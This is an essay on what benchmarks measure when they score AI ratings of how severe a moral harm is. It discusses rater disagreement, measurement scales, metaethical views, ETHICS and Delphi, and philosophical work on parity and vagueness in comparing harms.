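# Ground truth and rater disagreement in evaluating AI judgements of moral harm severity

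## What does it mean to score an AI's judgement of how severe a harm is?

Some tests of AI systems score a model's rating of how bad a harm is by comparing it with ratings that people gave. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, meaning a fixed set of questions and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. Moral questions are less certain to have right answers than arithmetic questions are, and questions about degree are less certain still, since people who agree that an act did harm may disagree widely about how much.

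In one such question, a man reads his partner's private messages every day for a year. She never finds out, and nothing in her life changes because of it. How bad is the harm, from 0 (no harm) to 100 (as bad as a harm can be)? The scenario and its question together are an *item*, and the people who answer it are *raters*. Suppose that ten raters give 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. Perhaps the lower five gave low scores because she never feels any effect, and the upper five gave high scores because he betrayed her for a year.

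The benchmark's authors combine the ten answers into one. The mean is 55, and so is the median, which is halfway between the two middle answers, 40 and 70. The authors store 55 as the item's *reference value*, the number against which they will score a model. A single reference value that is treated as correct, usually made by combining several raters' answers, is called a *gold label*. The model receives the same text and returns a number, and a program takes the difference between that number and 55. A model that answers 80 has an error of 25.

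But nobody answered 55. The closest raters are 15 points away on either side, while the answer of 80 matches one rater exactly and comes within ten points of four others. Scoring each model against the ten raters one at a time and averaging the errors almost closes the gap between the models, with an average error of 25 points for 55 and 28 for 80. Every answer from 40 to 70 has the same average error of 25, because moving within that range brings the model closer to five raters and takes it further from the other five by the same amount. So with the same ten ratings, the second model looks badly wrong under one scoring rule and only slightly worse than the first under another.

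We could ask which rule gets closer to the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer to the item, if it has one. Machine-learning researchers often use that phrase for whatever labels come with the data, which makes it easy to conclude "this harm is a 55" from "the raters' mean was 55", even though the first claim needs much more support.

### Severity and its neighbours

Severity is how bad a harm or wrong is. It is different from whether an act was wrong, how much blame or punishment someone deserves, and how dangerous a request is. Suppose a nurse injects a patient from a vial labelled saline. The manufacturer had filled the vial with something else, no check available to her would have revealed it, and the patient dies. The harm is about as severe as harms get, yet most people would say that the nurse did nothing wrong. Even someone who holds that the injection was wrong because of its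 result would hardly blame her or want her punished. If another nurse tells a chatbot this story and asks how hospitals prevent such mix-ups, the request is harmless, although it describes a death. A request for a way to swap the contents of vials unnoticed would be dangerous even if nobody had yet come to harm.

Raters asked to rate "how bad this is" could be answering any of these questions. In the example of the man who reads his partner's messages, the lower five raters may have been judging what happened to her, and the upper five what he did. If so, the two groups need not disagree about anything, and 55 is an average of answers to two different questions. The ten ratings alone can't show whether this happened. To find out, the researchers would have to ask the raters, or write separate questions for harm, wrongness and blame.

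### What the numbers can carry

Measurement theorists distinguish scales by which comparisons between numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, so a harm rated 80 is worse than one rated 40, but we can't tell how much worse. On an interval scale, equal differences in rating represent equal differences in severity, but zero is set by convention, as with temperature in Celsius. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, as with weight, so a harm rated 80 is twice as bad as one rated 40.

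Ratings on a slider from 0 to 100 may not form even an interval scale, although the slider looks like a ratio scale. Using their mean as the gold label assumes that equal gaps between ratings represent equal differences in severity. If the ten answers carry only order, any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. For instance, squaring each rating and dividing by 100 turns 20 into 4 and 90 into 81, while 0 and 100 stay the same. The mean of the new numbers is 37, which corresponds to about 61 on the original scale. The "correct" answer has moved by six points, although no rater has changed their mind.

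### What a reference value may stand for

When the authors store 55, they may mean that the harm really is that severe, as a matter of moral fact. If so, all ten raters could be wrong, and so could ten million, and a good enough argument could show that they were.

Or they may mean that 55 is a fact about how severe people judge the harm to be. Arguments about privacy or betrayal would then be irrelevant to whether the figure is right, but a larger or better-chosen sample of raters could show that it is wrong. The figure would also be an average, which here matches no individual rater's opinion.

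A third possibility is that the researchers stipulate that the mean of ten ratings counts as the right answer, much as the rules of a sport fix the penalty for a foul. We can still ask what purpose a stipulation serves, even though we can't refute it.

How much a high score matters depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that scores well may be right about some moral questions, predict a certain group's judgements well, or conform to somebody's rule. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no one could build a benchmark for whether a system's decisions are morally correct. They would rather researchers speak of values than of ethics, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

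### From ETHICS to graded benchmarks

In practice, researchers have mixed the three from early on. In August 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset with the paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It consists of short scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote most of the scenarios, and longer ones came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Hendrycks and colleagues kept scenarios when at least four of five new labels matched, and Reddit stories when at least 95% of the votes fell on one side. They put about 1,000 contentious items in a separate set.

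The filter makes sense if the aim is to test a model on morality that people share, as the paper's title suggests. It would also have kept the case of the man with his partner's messages, which divides raters five to five, out of the main test. A high score on the remaining examples is therefore evidence only about clear cases. *JETHICS* (2025) describes a Japanese counterpart that also excludes examples with split evaluations.

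Most of ETHICS requires yes-or-no answers. Its section on well-being, labelled utilitarianism, comes closest to measuring severity, and the human labels there rank pairs of scenarios rather than give each one a number. A model assigns each scenario a value for how pleasant it is, and earns credit if its values put the pair in the same order as people did. ETHICS gives two reasons for using rankings. First, if a function *U* represents how good various outcomes are, then *aU* + *b* represents them equally well for any positive *a* and any *b*, so there is no single correct number for a scenario. In the terms above, ETHICS treats well-being as an interval scale but tests only the order. Second, raters using a coarse numerical scale would have trouble separating scenarios that are almost equally good. The drawback is that the score ignores the size of the difference, so a model that puts torture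 slightly below an awkward dinner gets the same credit as one that puts it a thousand units below.

People can disagree even about how to order a pair. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the parts on duties, virtues and utilitarianism. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts needed more context to be answered correctly. They also objected that pleasantness is a poor test of utilitarianism, because only one form of the theory, hedonism, is concerned solely with pleasure and pain. Both have professional training in philosophy and regard their labels as more expert than the originals. It isn't obvious that this training makes someone a better judge of which of two experiences is more pleasant, and a percentage from 100 items is rough. Still,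 a model marked wrong on one of the disputed pairs may only have given the same answer as the philosophers.

In 2021 a group around the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi, a system that answered moral questions from the public. The group trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, some of which came from ETHICS (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Its replies were mostly short phrases such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong". The public sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and the website carried a disclaimer within days.

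Delphi also shows how the meaning of a reference value can change while the score stays the same. The 2021 paper said that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on examples it had not seen. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same 92.8% as the share of cases in which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. It describes the crowdworkers as primarily educated, white and based in the US, and declines to endorse their labels as correct. The earlier paper may have used "correct" only as machine-learning jargon, since it already called its approach descriptive. But a reader who took the word literally would have concluded that a machine was right about morality more than nine times in ten.

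In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) doubted that calling the project descriptive was an adequate defence. They argued that a system that returns "it's wrong" is telling people what they ought to do, whatever its makers intended the data to describe. They also argued that an average of existing opinions can't replace the debate through which people arrive at their norms and revise them. This objection applies most strongly to Delphi as a public oracle. A benchmark that only compares a model's answers with people's answers doesn't tell anyone what they ought to do, at least until a developer starts training models to raise the score.

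Talat and colleagues' other complaint bears directly on severity. Delphi responded "it's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy". Doing so is bad for the drinker's health, but, as they point out, it isn't unethical. The training data mixed medical advice, religious rules and political positions with moral judgements, so "bad" meant different things in different items.

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers moved towards graded answers and designs that keep disagreement instead of filtering it out. PluriHarms collects ratings of harm on a scale and includes items that divide people, and MoReBench grades the reasons a model gives. In UniMoral, from 2025, annotators for each language label the scenarios and answer questionnaires about their moral outlook. In benchmarks of this kind, the ten ratings from 20 to 90 count as a finding, whereas ETHICS would have treated the item as faulty.

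Much of the field still relies on older datasets, however. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues in the Northern European Journal of Language Technology, reviewed 45 datasets and traced the vast majority back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which were all built mainly from Reddit posts and crowdsourced work. Nine of the 45 gave at most the name of a moral theory, and eight others specified no theoretical basis. The survey's main criticism is that most of the datasets relied on laypeople to turn complex theoretical ideas into test items. The four theory-based parts of ETHICS, for example, came entirely from English-speaking workers in North America and Great Britain, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

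Lay raters are still the right people to ask if the reference value is meant to report what people judge, and the survey recommends representative samples for that purpose. The problem is that many benchmarks collect lay opinion and then report a model's "accuracy", which treats the raters' answers as the moral truth. Clausen and colleagues prefer the word "agreement", and add that even a perfectly representative sample would not by itself supply correct moral answers.

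## Does a correct severity rating presuppose moral facts?

If researchers report how accurate a model is on moral questions, they imply that there is something for its answers to be accurate about. LaCroix and Luccioni think that this is where moral benchmarks go wrong. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth with which to compare a model's answers.
2. In ethics, a ground truth would require moral facts, and we would have to be able to know them.
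3. Experts disagree about whether there are any moral facts.
4. So researchers who claim to benchmark ethics rely on an assumption that they have done nothing to support.

A moral fact, in this sense, is true whatever anyone thinks about it. If it is a moral fact that a man does his partner serious harm by reading her messages, that is true even in a society where everybody considers it normal.

This argument supports only the conclusion that nobody is entitled to assume that moral facts exist. They might still exist, and the benchmark's answers might even be right. LaCroix and Luccioni hold that benchmarking ethics is impossible, so they need a reason that works even if there are moral facts.

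They find one in the "long tail", the huge number of individually rare situations, some of which a widely used system will eventually meet. No dataset can cover them all. They note that a chess program in an unfamiliar position loses a game at worst, whereas a system that makes moral decisions can hurt someone. A severity benchmark might contain a thousand items about insults, thefts and injuries, and none about a man who clones a dead stranger's voice and phones the widow. Such gaps are a good reason not to infer from a high score that a model will judge well everywhere, but they don't show that the thousand items lack correct answers. Tests of medical diagnosis have gaps too, and nobody concludes from them that there is no fact about what a patient is suffering from.

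Disagreement among experts does not always prevent us from marking answers right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist, but teachers can still mark arithmetic homework because people who know how to add agree on how to check a sum. We have no such check for the messages, though some moral questions look almost as easy as sums. A model that gives a year of torture 5 out of 100 has surely made a mistake, and philosophers of nearly every school would like to be able to say so, even though they disagree about what the mistake consists in.

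### What could make a rating mistaken?

*Moral realists* hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For them, rating the torture 5 is a mistake because it really was far worse than that. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends a particularly strong version, on which moral facts are not a kind of natural fact. But he also points out that realism is only the view that some moral truths are objective, not that all are. A realist can consistently hold that torture is objectively worse than snooping and that no fact settles whether snooping is a 55. Realism also doesn't provide a method for finding the right number, which benchmark designers would need.

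*Error theorists* think that moral claims purport to describe objective moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so all these claims are false. On this view, 5 and 95 are equally wrong as ratings of how morally bad the torture was. An error theorist could still grade a model's estimate of how long the victim spent in hospital, because that isn't a moral question.

According to *relativists*, whether a moral claim is true depends on the standards of some person or group. Suppose that the lower five raters of the messages case share a standard on which only felt effects matter, and the upper five share one on which betrayal matters a lot. Then all ten may be right by their own standards. A model can still be mistaken, but only relative to a specified standard, and the mean of 55 may not be correct by anyone's standard. Relativism has a well-known problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of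 Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes for the crudest form of the view. If each side is only reporting its own attitudes, the two sides don't contradict each other, although they certainly seem to.

*Constructivists* think that moral truths are whatever people would accept from a suitable standpoint, for instance if they were well informed, impartial and consistent. All ten raters could then be mistaken, because it's possible that none of them rated from that standpoint. To find the correct rating, researchers would have to work out what the raters would say if they did.

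For *expressivists*, a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A slider suits this view rather well because disapproval comes in degrees. Early versions, such as A. J. Ayer's emotivism of the 1930s, implied that moral claims are neither true nor false, so a rating of 5 for torture is callous but not incorrect. Later expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, have tried to explain how moral claims can still be called true. On their account, to call a rating mistaken is to reject the attitude behind it from a standpoint one considers better. The benchmark's designers may then say that 5 is wrong, but in saying so they take a moral stand.

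So LaCroix and Luccioni go too far when they claim that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if realism were false. Relativists, constructivists and later expressivists can all reject realism and still explain how a rating could be mistaken. Only error theory and the older emotivism rule this out. But none of these views implies that the mean of ten crowdworkers' ratings is the correct answer, as the usual practice assumes. A relativist might accept the mean as correct if the ten shared a standard, but someone would have to show that they did.

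LaCroix and Luccioni's proposal to speak of values fits this result better than their impossibility claim does. Researchers would make statements of the form "model *M* aligns with the set of values *V* in context *C*". For severity, they might say that a model's ratings of harms between partners match those of a representative sample of Canadian adults. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that we would need to specify these variables even if we discovered that utilitarianism was true, because we would still have to ask whose utility counts.

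The proposal provides a label, but I think people who have to choose a model also need a recommendation.

A benchmark could accurately show that a model shares the values of a gang of kidnappers. It is honest to state whose values a score reflects, but someone still has to argue that those values are good ones for the model to have.

### Measuring agreement and calling it that

Benchmark designers could avoid most of this by claiming only to measure agreement with people's ratings, and taking no position on whether those ratings are right.

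LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, considers a similar reply from a critic who doubts that there are moral facts. The critic argues that if there are none, social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that we can measure, and survey data are the right tool. LaCroix accepts this but calls it "beside the point", because researchers often collect sociological facts and then present them as ethical ones. He fears that, over time, people come to treat social acceptability as ethics itself.

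His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game about unavoidable accidents involving self-driving cars. Players chose between outcomes, such as sparing the young or the old, and supplied nearly 40 million data points. Edmond Awad, one of its authors, said its purpose was purely descriptive. But Awad and two of his co-authors also worked on a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions, which would use the players' choices to help determine what a car should do.

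This is a good objection to a misleading label, but it doesn't apply to researchers who consistently describe what they measure as agreement. They need not derive an "ought" from an "is", a fallacy that LaCroix also finds in this field. For example, a company may want its moderators to deal first with the posts that users consider most harmful. That gives it a practical reason to want a model that predicts users' ratings, and it can defend that reason openly. It commits the fallacy only if it concludes from the ratings alone that those posts are the most harmful.

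LaCroix also objects that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Philosophers use the trolley problem to find out why it seems acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it. The exercise shows what might explain these intuitions if people have them, so marking a machine on its choice misunderstands the purpose. But most severity items aren't dilemmas. Someone rating a year of snooping doesn't have to choose between two terrible options, and the case wasn't designed to resist an answer, so we need some other reason to think it has no correct rating.

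### The argument from disagreement

The raters' disagreement might seem to count against moral facts. Philosophers have long argued about whether moral disagreement does so, and the best-known modern argument that it does comes from the error theorist John Mackie in 1977. Moral codes vary between societies, periods and classes, and Mackie thought this variation was easier to explain if the codes reflect how people live than if people perceive objective values, mostly very badly. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. He thought scientific disagreement was different because it comes from speculating on too little evidence.

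As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. People might approve of monogamy out of habit whether or not it is objectively good. If he is right, we don't need moral facts to explain what people believe. That removes one possible reason to think moral facts exist, but it doesn't show that there are none. To show that, we would also need the premise that if moral facts existed, people would come to agree about them under favourable conditions.

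Enoch considers many arguments from disagreement against realism and concludes that disagreement itself has almost no weight. The simplest version fails because disagreement doesn't show that neither side is right. Many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we don't, but the Greeks may have been wrong. Arguments that antirealism best explains the disagreement are stronger, but Enoch thinks realists can explain it easily enough. Moral questions are often hard, people reason badly, and many don't care to imagine themselves in someone else's position.

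Enoch attributes moral disagreement mainly to people's interests. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we ought to give nearly all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, Enoch says, it is unsurprising that almost everyone disagrees, because anyone who agreed would have to give up either their belongings or their good opinion of themselves. He adds that the disagreement over American slavery would be much more surprising if the South had opposed it and the North had seen nothing wrong with it.

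Self-interest explains some differences in severity ratings better than others. It could easily explain why landlords and tenants differ over how bad an eviction is. It is less obvious what any rater would gain from a low score in the messages case, unless some of them have read a partner's messages themselves.

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed an example of a moral disagreement that would survive even if people agreed on the non-moral facts and reasoned well. They drew on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic white people in the American South than in the North, which Cohen and Nisbett attributed to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect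 a man's cattle from thieves. Two people might agree on the exact wording of an insult and on its consequences, yet one might rate the harm at 70 and the other at 15.

Doris and Plakias offered this tentatively, and realists have several replies. One is that people on one or both sides might change their minds if they reflected more and tried to make their moral beliefs fit together. The evidence about Southern violence doesn't show whether they would. Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, thinks honour norms differ deeply from liberal ones, which supports Doris and Plakias. But he also finds honour's principles plausible in some contexts, and takes this to support pluralism, the view that there is more than one sound set of values, rather than the denial of moral facts.

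Other realists say that people in such disputes still share the same basic values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a Notre Dame dissertation, rejects this defence. Even if it were right, it would help little with severity, because a severity rating depends on how raters weigh those values. Raters who agree that privacy and peace of mind both matter can still be 50 points apart because they weigh them differently.

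Enoch's most general reply uses an example from arithmetic. Joan and John, both careful and sober, do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already believe the calculation has one answer. Someone who already believes in moral facts can likewise conclude that when two thoughtful people disagree about drug laws, at least one of them is mistaken.

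This lets realists keep their view, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. Enoch himself allows that an apparently faultless disagreement has some weight for someone undecided about realism. The comparison with mathematics also has limits. Joan and John can usually check their working and find the error. Mathematicians do disagree about deeper questions, such as which axioms of set theory are true, but Jonas (2019) argues in *Mathematical and moral disagreement* that pluralism about mathematics makes those disputes easier to reconcile with realism than moral disputes are. Two systems of axioms might each describe its own structure, whereas two people who rate the same betrayal seem to be talking about one thing.

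### When would the raters' disagreement matter?

To know whether the ten ratings from 20 to 90 are evidence about whether moral facts exist, we would have to make sure that all ten raters were judging the harm and not how wrong the man was to do it. We would also have to check that they use the slider in the same way, since two raters who think a harm equally severe may rate it 70 and 50. They would also have to imagine the same events. Some may assume that he suspected an affair and others that he enjoyed having power over her, but the scenario supports neither assumption.

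Then we would give the raters time to think, let them hear one another's reasons, and find out whether any of them had something at stake. If the ratings converged around 60, the original spread would have reflected haste and missing details. If five people still said 30 and five still said 80, we would have something like the case Doris and Plakias were looking for.

Even that would cover only one item. Realism claims only that there are some objective moral truths, so the pattern would have to recur across many important cases, including ones that now look easy. We would also need a reason to expect people in such good conditions to find the moral facts if there were any. Without that reason, a realist can treat the raters like Joan and John.

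An ordinary crowdsourced rating can't meet these conditions, because it is a single number from a stranger who has read only a few lines. Disagreement in such data is therefore very weak evidence against moral facts, and agreement isn't much better as evidence for them. If ten people who eat chicken every week all give a low rating to the suffering of chickens on a factory farm, their shared interest could explain the result as well as the truth could. So when ETHICS kept only the scenarios on which people agreed, it produced clearer data about opinion but didn't establish that those opinions were true.

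A split that survived every check might also arise because the harm is serious but has no exact severity. Enoch doubts that such indeterminacy explains much moral disagreement. If a question has no definite answer, then everyone who insists on one is mistaken, and we have to explain two errors instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that competent people would notice the indeterminacy and stop holding confident views. Both worries are weaker when people answer with a slider, because a rater who thinks the harm has no exact severity must still leave the slider somewhere, and the program will record 30 or 80 as if she had meant exactly that number.

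## Can a harm be severe without having an exact severity?

Moral realists can hold that some harms are worse than others without believing that any harm has an exact severity score. Similarly, geologists rank minerals by which ones can scratch others. This ranking is objective, but it doesn't measure how much harder topaz is than quartz.

Exact moral numbers have long seemed somewhat comic. In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu recalls that the Pythagoreans assigned the number 4 to justice, and that Socrates, probably mocking them, says in Plato's *Republic* that the just and the unjust man differ in pleasure and pain by 729. Aristotle more sensibly advised being content to indicate the truth roughly.

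Severity might be inexact because harms have a definite order, from less to more severe, but no exact distances between them. It might be even less exact if some pairs of harms have no order.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a manager reads an employee's diary aloud to thirty colleagues at a staff meeting. In a separate case, a thief steals a month's wages from a man who never gets them back. Suppose we also know everything relevant about both cases, including how long the employee felt ashamed and how much the man had in savings. Many people would say that neither harm is worse than the other.

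Perhaps they are equally bad, then. But if they were, making the humiliation slightly worse should tip the balance. Add a thirty-first colleague to the meeting. The humiliation is now a little worse than it was, yet it still doesn't seem worse than the theft. The argument runs as follows:

1. Neither the humiliation nor the theft is worse than the other.
2. The humiliation with 31 witnesses is worse than the humiliation with 30.
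3. The humiliation with 31 witnesses is not worse than the theft.
4. If the original harms were equally bad, anything worse than the original humiliation would also be worse than the theft.
5. So the original harms were not equally bad, and none of the three usual relations (worse, less bad, equally bad) holds between them.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument because their examples usually involve good things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's version, which compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

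If the argument works, a severity scale can't place both harms correctly. Scores of 63 and 60 imply that one is worse, and two scores of 60 imply that they are equally bad. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that such a pair can't be placed even on a purely ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are.

The difficulty arises only when we ask how bad the harms are overall. The theft clearly did more financial damage, for example. A benchmark's designers could therefore ask several narrower questions, but to get one figure for overall severity, they would still have to weigh shame against money.

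### Parity, vagueness or ignorance?

Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal in creativity, but it would be odd to conclude that we can't compare them at all. Derek Parfit held a similar view about what he called imprecise equality. He thought the imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than a result of vague concepts or ignorance.

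To show that such pairs are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can make a similar series of humiliations. It starts with a colleague mispronouncing a woman's name once, which is clearly less bad than the theft of a month's wages, and gets worse in tiny steps until it reaches the diary. Chang thinks that when two things are very different, a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. So if we can compare the mispronounced name with the theft, we can also compare the diary with the theft.

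Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but anyone who applies that at every step will end up calling a single grain a heap. Chang's small steps may go wrong in the same way.

If Chang is right, the humiliation and the theft are on a par, and a model is mistaken if it calls either one worse or the two equal. An answer key that contains any of these judgements rewards an error. Neither a forced choice nor a slider lets a model answer that the harms are on a par.

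Preferences may be easier to grade. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On his account, one rater may reasonably prefer to suffer the theft and another the humiliation. A benchmark that asked for such preferences would have to accept both answers. It could do this by recording each rater's response set, which contains all the ratings she considers reasonable.

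Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each harm a range of severities can't represent parity either. On this approach, one harm counts as worse than another only when its whole range lies above the other's. The problem appears if we make the theft slightly worse as well, say by a few coins, and this doesn't settle the comparison any more than the extra witness did.

If the original humiliation has the range 40 to 60, the humiliation with 31 witnesses must have a range that starts above 60, because it is worse. The theft is on a par with the humiliation with 31 witnesses, so the theft's range must also reach above 60. The slightly larger theft is worse than the original theft, so its whole range must be above 60. That makes the larger theft worse than the original humiliation, which contradicts our assumption that a few coins made no such difference.

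John Broome thinks that cases of this kind involve vagueness and need no fourth relation. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. "Worse than" may have borderline cases too. On the usual version of this view, one of the three ordinary relations holds between the humiliation and the theft, but it is indeterminate which. The first premise of the small-improvement argument is then not true, because it isn't false that one of the harms is worse. Adding the extra witness doesn't settle anything, because the new case is borderline too.

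In that case, if a model answers that the humiliation is worse, its answer is neither true nor false. The benchmark therefore has no good reason to mark that answer wrong or the opposite answer right.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for parity, using what he calls the collapsing principle. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, states this principle for comparisons of every kind. In our case, the principle implies that if "the theft is worse than the humiliation" is false, and "the humiliation is worse than the theft" is not false, then the second claim is true.

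In a series of ever worse humiliations, those in the middle might be on a par with the theft. The boundary between these and the ones that are worse than the theft is presumably blurred. For a humiliation on this boundary, it is false that the theft is worse, but not false that the humiliation is worse. By the collapsing principle, the humiliation is therefore worse, so it wasn't on a blurred boundary after all. Broome concludes that there can't be a middle zone of parity.

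Few of his critics accept the principle as it stands. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that it leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases. Gustafsson disputes the contradiction but still finds the principle implausible, while Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version meant to avoid the usual counterexamples. The vagueness reading can also be defended without the principle, as Elson does in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Others point out that we have to accept vague words anyway, so explaining the hard cases by vagueness is simpler than adding a new relation.

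Comparing the humiliation with the theft can't by itself show whether Chang or Broome is right. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument fails to distinguish pairs that we can't compare from pairs whose comparison is merely indeterminate. People would hesitate in either case, and would still hesitate after the thirty-first colleague walked in.

There may also be an exact answer that we don't know. If our ignorance is ordinary, learning more about the two victims would help. But some philosophers, known as epistemicists, believe that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. Timothy Williamson, for instance, thinks that an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, though nobody can know it. On this view, the thirty-first witness might be the one who makes the humiliation worse than the theft.

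It is hard to believe that every harm has an exact severity. It is also hard to believe that baldness has a sharp boundary, but epistemicists defend that view and have replies to the standard objections. Some philosophers also argue from language that harms have an exact ranking. They hold that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things must be at least as bad as the other.

If two harms have a true ranking that nobody can know, any answer that ranks them is right or wrong, but nobody can grade it reliably. A model may lose points for the correct answer. Recruiting many more raters would give a more precise estimate of opinion, but it wouldn't reveal the true ranking.

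Some answers are wrong on all three readings. A year of torture is worse than a rude remark, and we can see this without resolving borderline cases. A model's rankings can also be inconsistent. If it ranks the humiliation with 30 witnesses as worse than the theft, and the theft as worse than the humiliation with 31, its rankings imply that an extra witness makes the humiliation less severe. A benchmark can penalise that combination even if there are no grounds for penalising either answer alone.

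### Is the vagueness in our words or in the world?

On the vagueness reading, defining "severe" more carefully might help, but that depends on where the vagueness comes from.

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that moral realists can't attribute moral vagueness to language. She claims that if moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, then any moral vagueness does too, and it would remain even for all-knowing speakers of a perfect language. In one of her examples, a father is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no particular second at which looking away becomes wrong.

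Schoenfield argues that a moral realist can hardly treat vagueness about what is permissible as vagueness in the word alone. Small changes in how people use a vague word like "bald" change what it applies to. If "permissible" worked that way, a couple agonising over whether an abortion is permissible could find out by surveying how their community uses the word, which a realist can hardly accept. The word may instead keep its meaning when usage shifts a little, because its role in practical reasoning or the moral properties themselves fix that meaning. But if these don't pick out one exact boundary, Schoenfield thinks the world is indefinite and not just the word. She also rejects Williamson's epistemicism for moral terms, since his explanation of why we can't know the boundaries depends on the same small shifts in usage.

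A severity benchmark built from crowdworkers' ratings looks rather like the couple's survey. Schoenfield leaves open whether other people's moral judgements are good testimony, so a realist could still treat the ratings as evidence of how bad a harm is. But a realist can't say that the way people use the scale makes the harm a 55.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that realists can treat moral vagueness as a feature of language. He suggests that "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to draw the conclusions we draw from calling an act wrong, such as that we should blame the person who did it. Several precise properties with slightly different boundaries might do this equally well, and then it is indeterminate which of them we mean. Small changes in which acts people call wrong don't affect which properties do this, so the couple's survey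 wouldn't settle anything. The view requires a great many precise moral properties, which Sud admits realists may not find attractive.

Others criticize the survey example itself. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) objects that Schoenfield assumes linguistic data could resolve a moral borderline case. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, raises a similar objection and develops a view on which the reference of moral words can shift with both usage and factors beyond our control. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends unknowable boundaries against recent criticism. Giving up realism doesn't remove the problem, since expressivists also have to explain borderline cases. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, thinks they can do so by treating such cases as questions that resist inquiry.

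Most of these philosophers discuss permissibility, which is a yes-or-no matter. Severity comes in degrees, but it could still be vague. Schoenfield mentions that a purely scalar moral theory, with no terms like "permissible" or "required", would contain no moral vagueness, but she also thinks that "all things considered better than" is plausibly vague. It seems better to amputate someone's arm than to let a billion people die, and not better to amputate it to save one life, but it is hard to believe that some exact number of lives makes the difference. "Worse than" could be vague in the same way, so a severity scale without cut-offs could still have borderline comparisons.

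This dispute matters less for marking a single answer than for improving the question. If it is indeterminate which of the two harms is worse, a model that picks the theft hasn't said anything false, whether the indeterminacy comes from our language or from the world. For designers who want a better question, the source matters. If only the word "severity" is vague, a sharper definition picks one of the meanings the word could already have had. If the moral facts are indefinite, the sharper question may have an answer, but we won't have discovered how severe the harm was all along.

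### When the scenario leaves too much out

An item can also lack a correct rating simply because its text is too short. "A thief takes a month's wages from a man" could describe a victim who barely notices the loss or one who loses his home. Each situation may have an exact severity, but raters can't tell from the text which one to rate.

In Schoenfield's park example, how long the father may look away depends on details such as the number of other adults nearby, the child's maturity and the time of day. Someone who knew all this might still face a borderline case, but without these details we can't tell which case we are judging. We can often tell the two problems apart by adding the missing details. If raters then agree, the original item was underdescribed. If they know everything relevant and still can't rank the harm, parity, vagueness and unknowable values become serious possibilities.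 Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin found that underdescription was not rare when they relabelled prompts from ETHICS.

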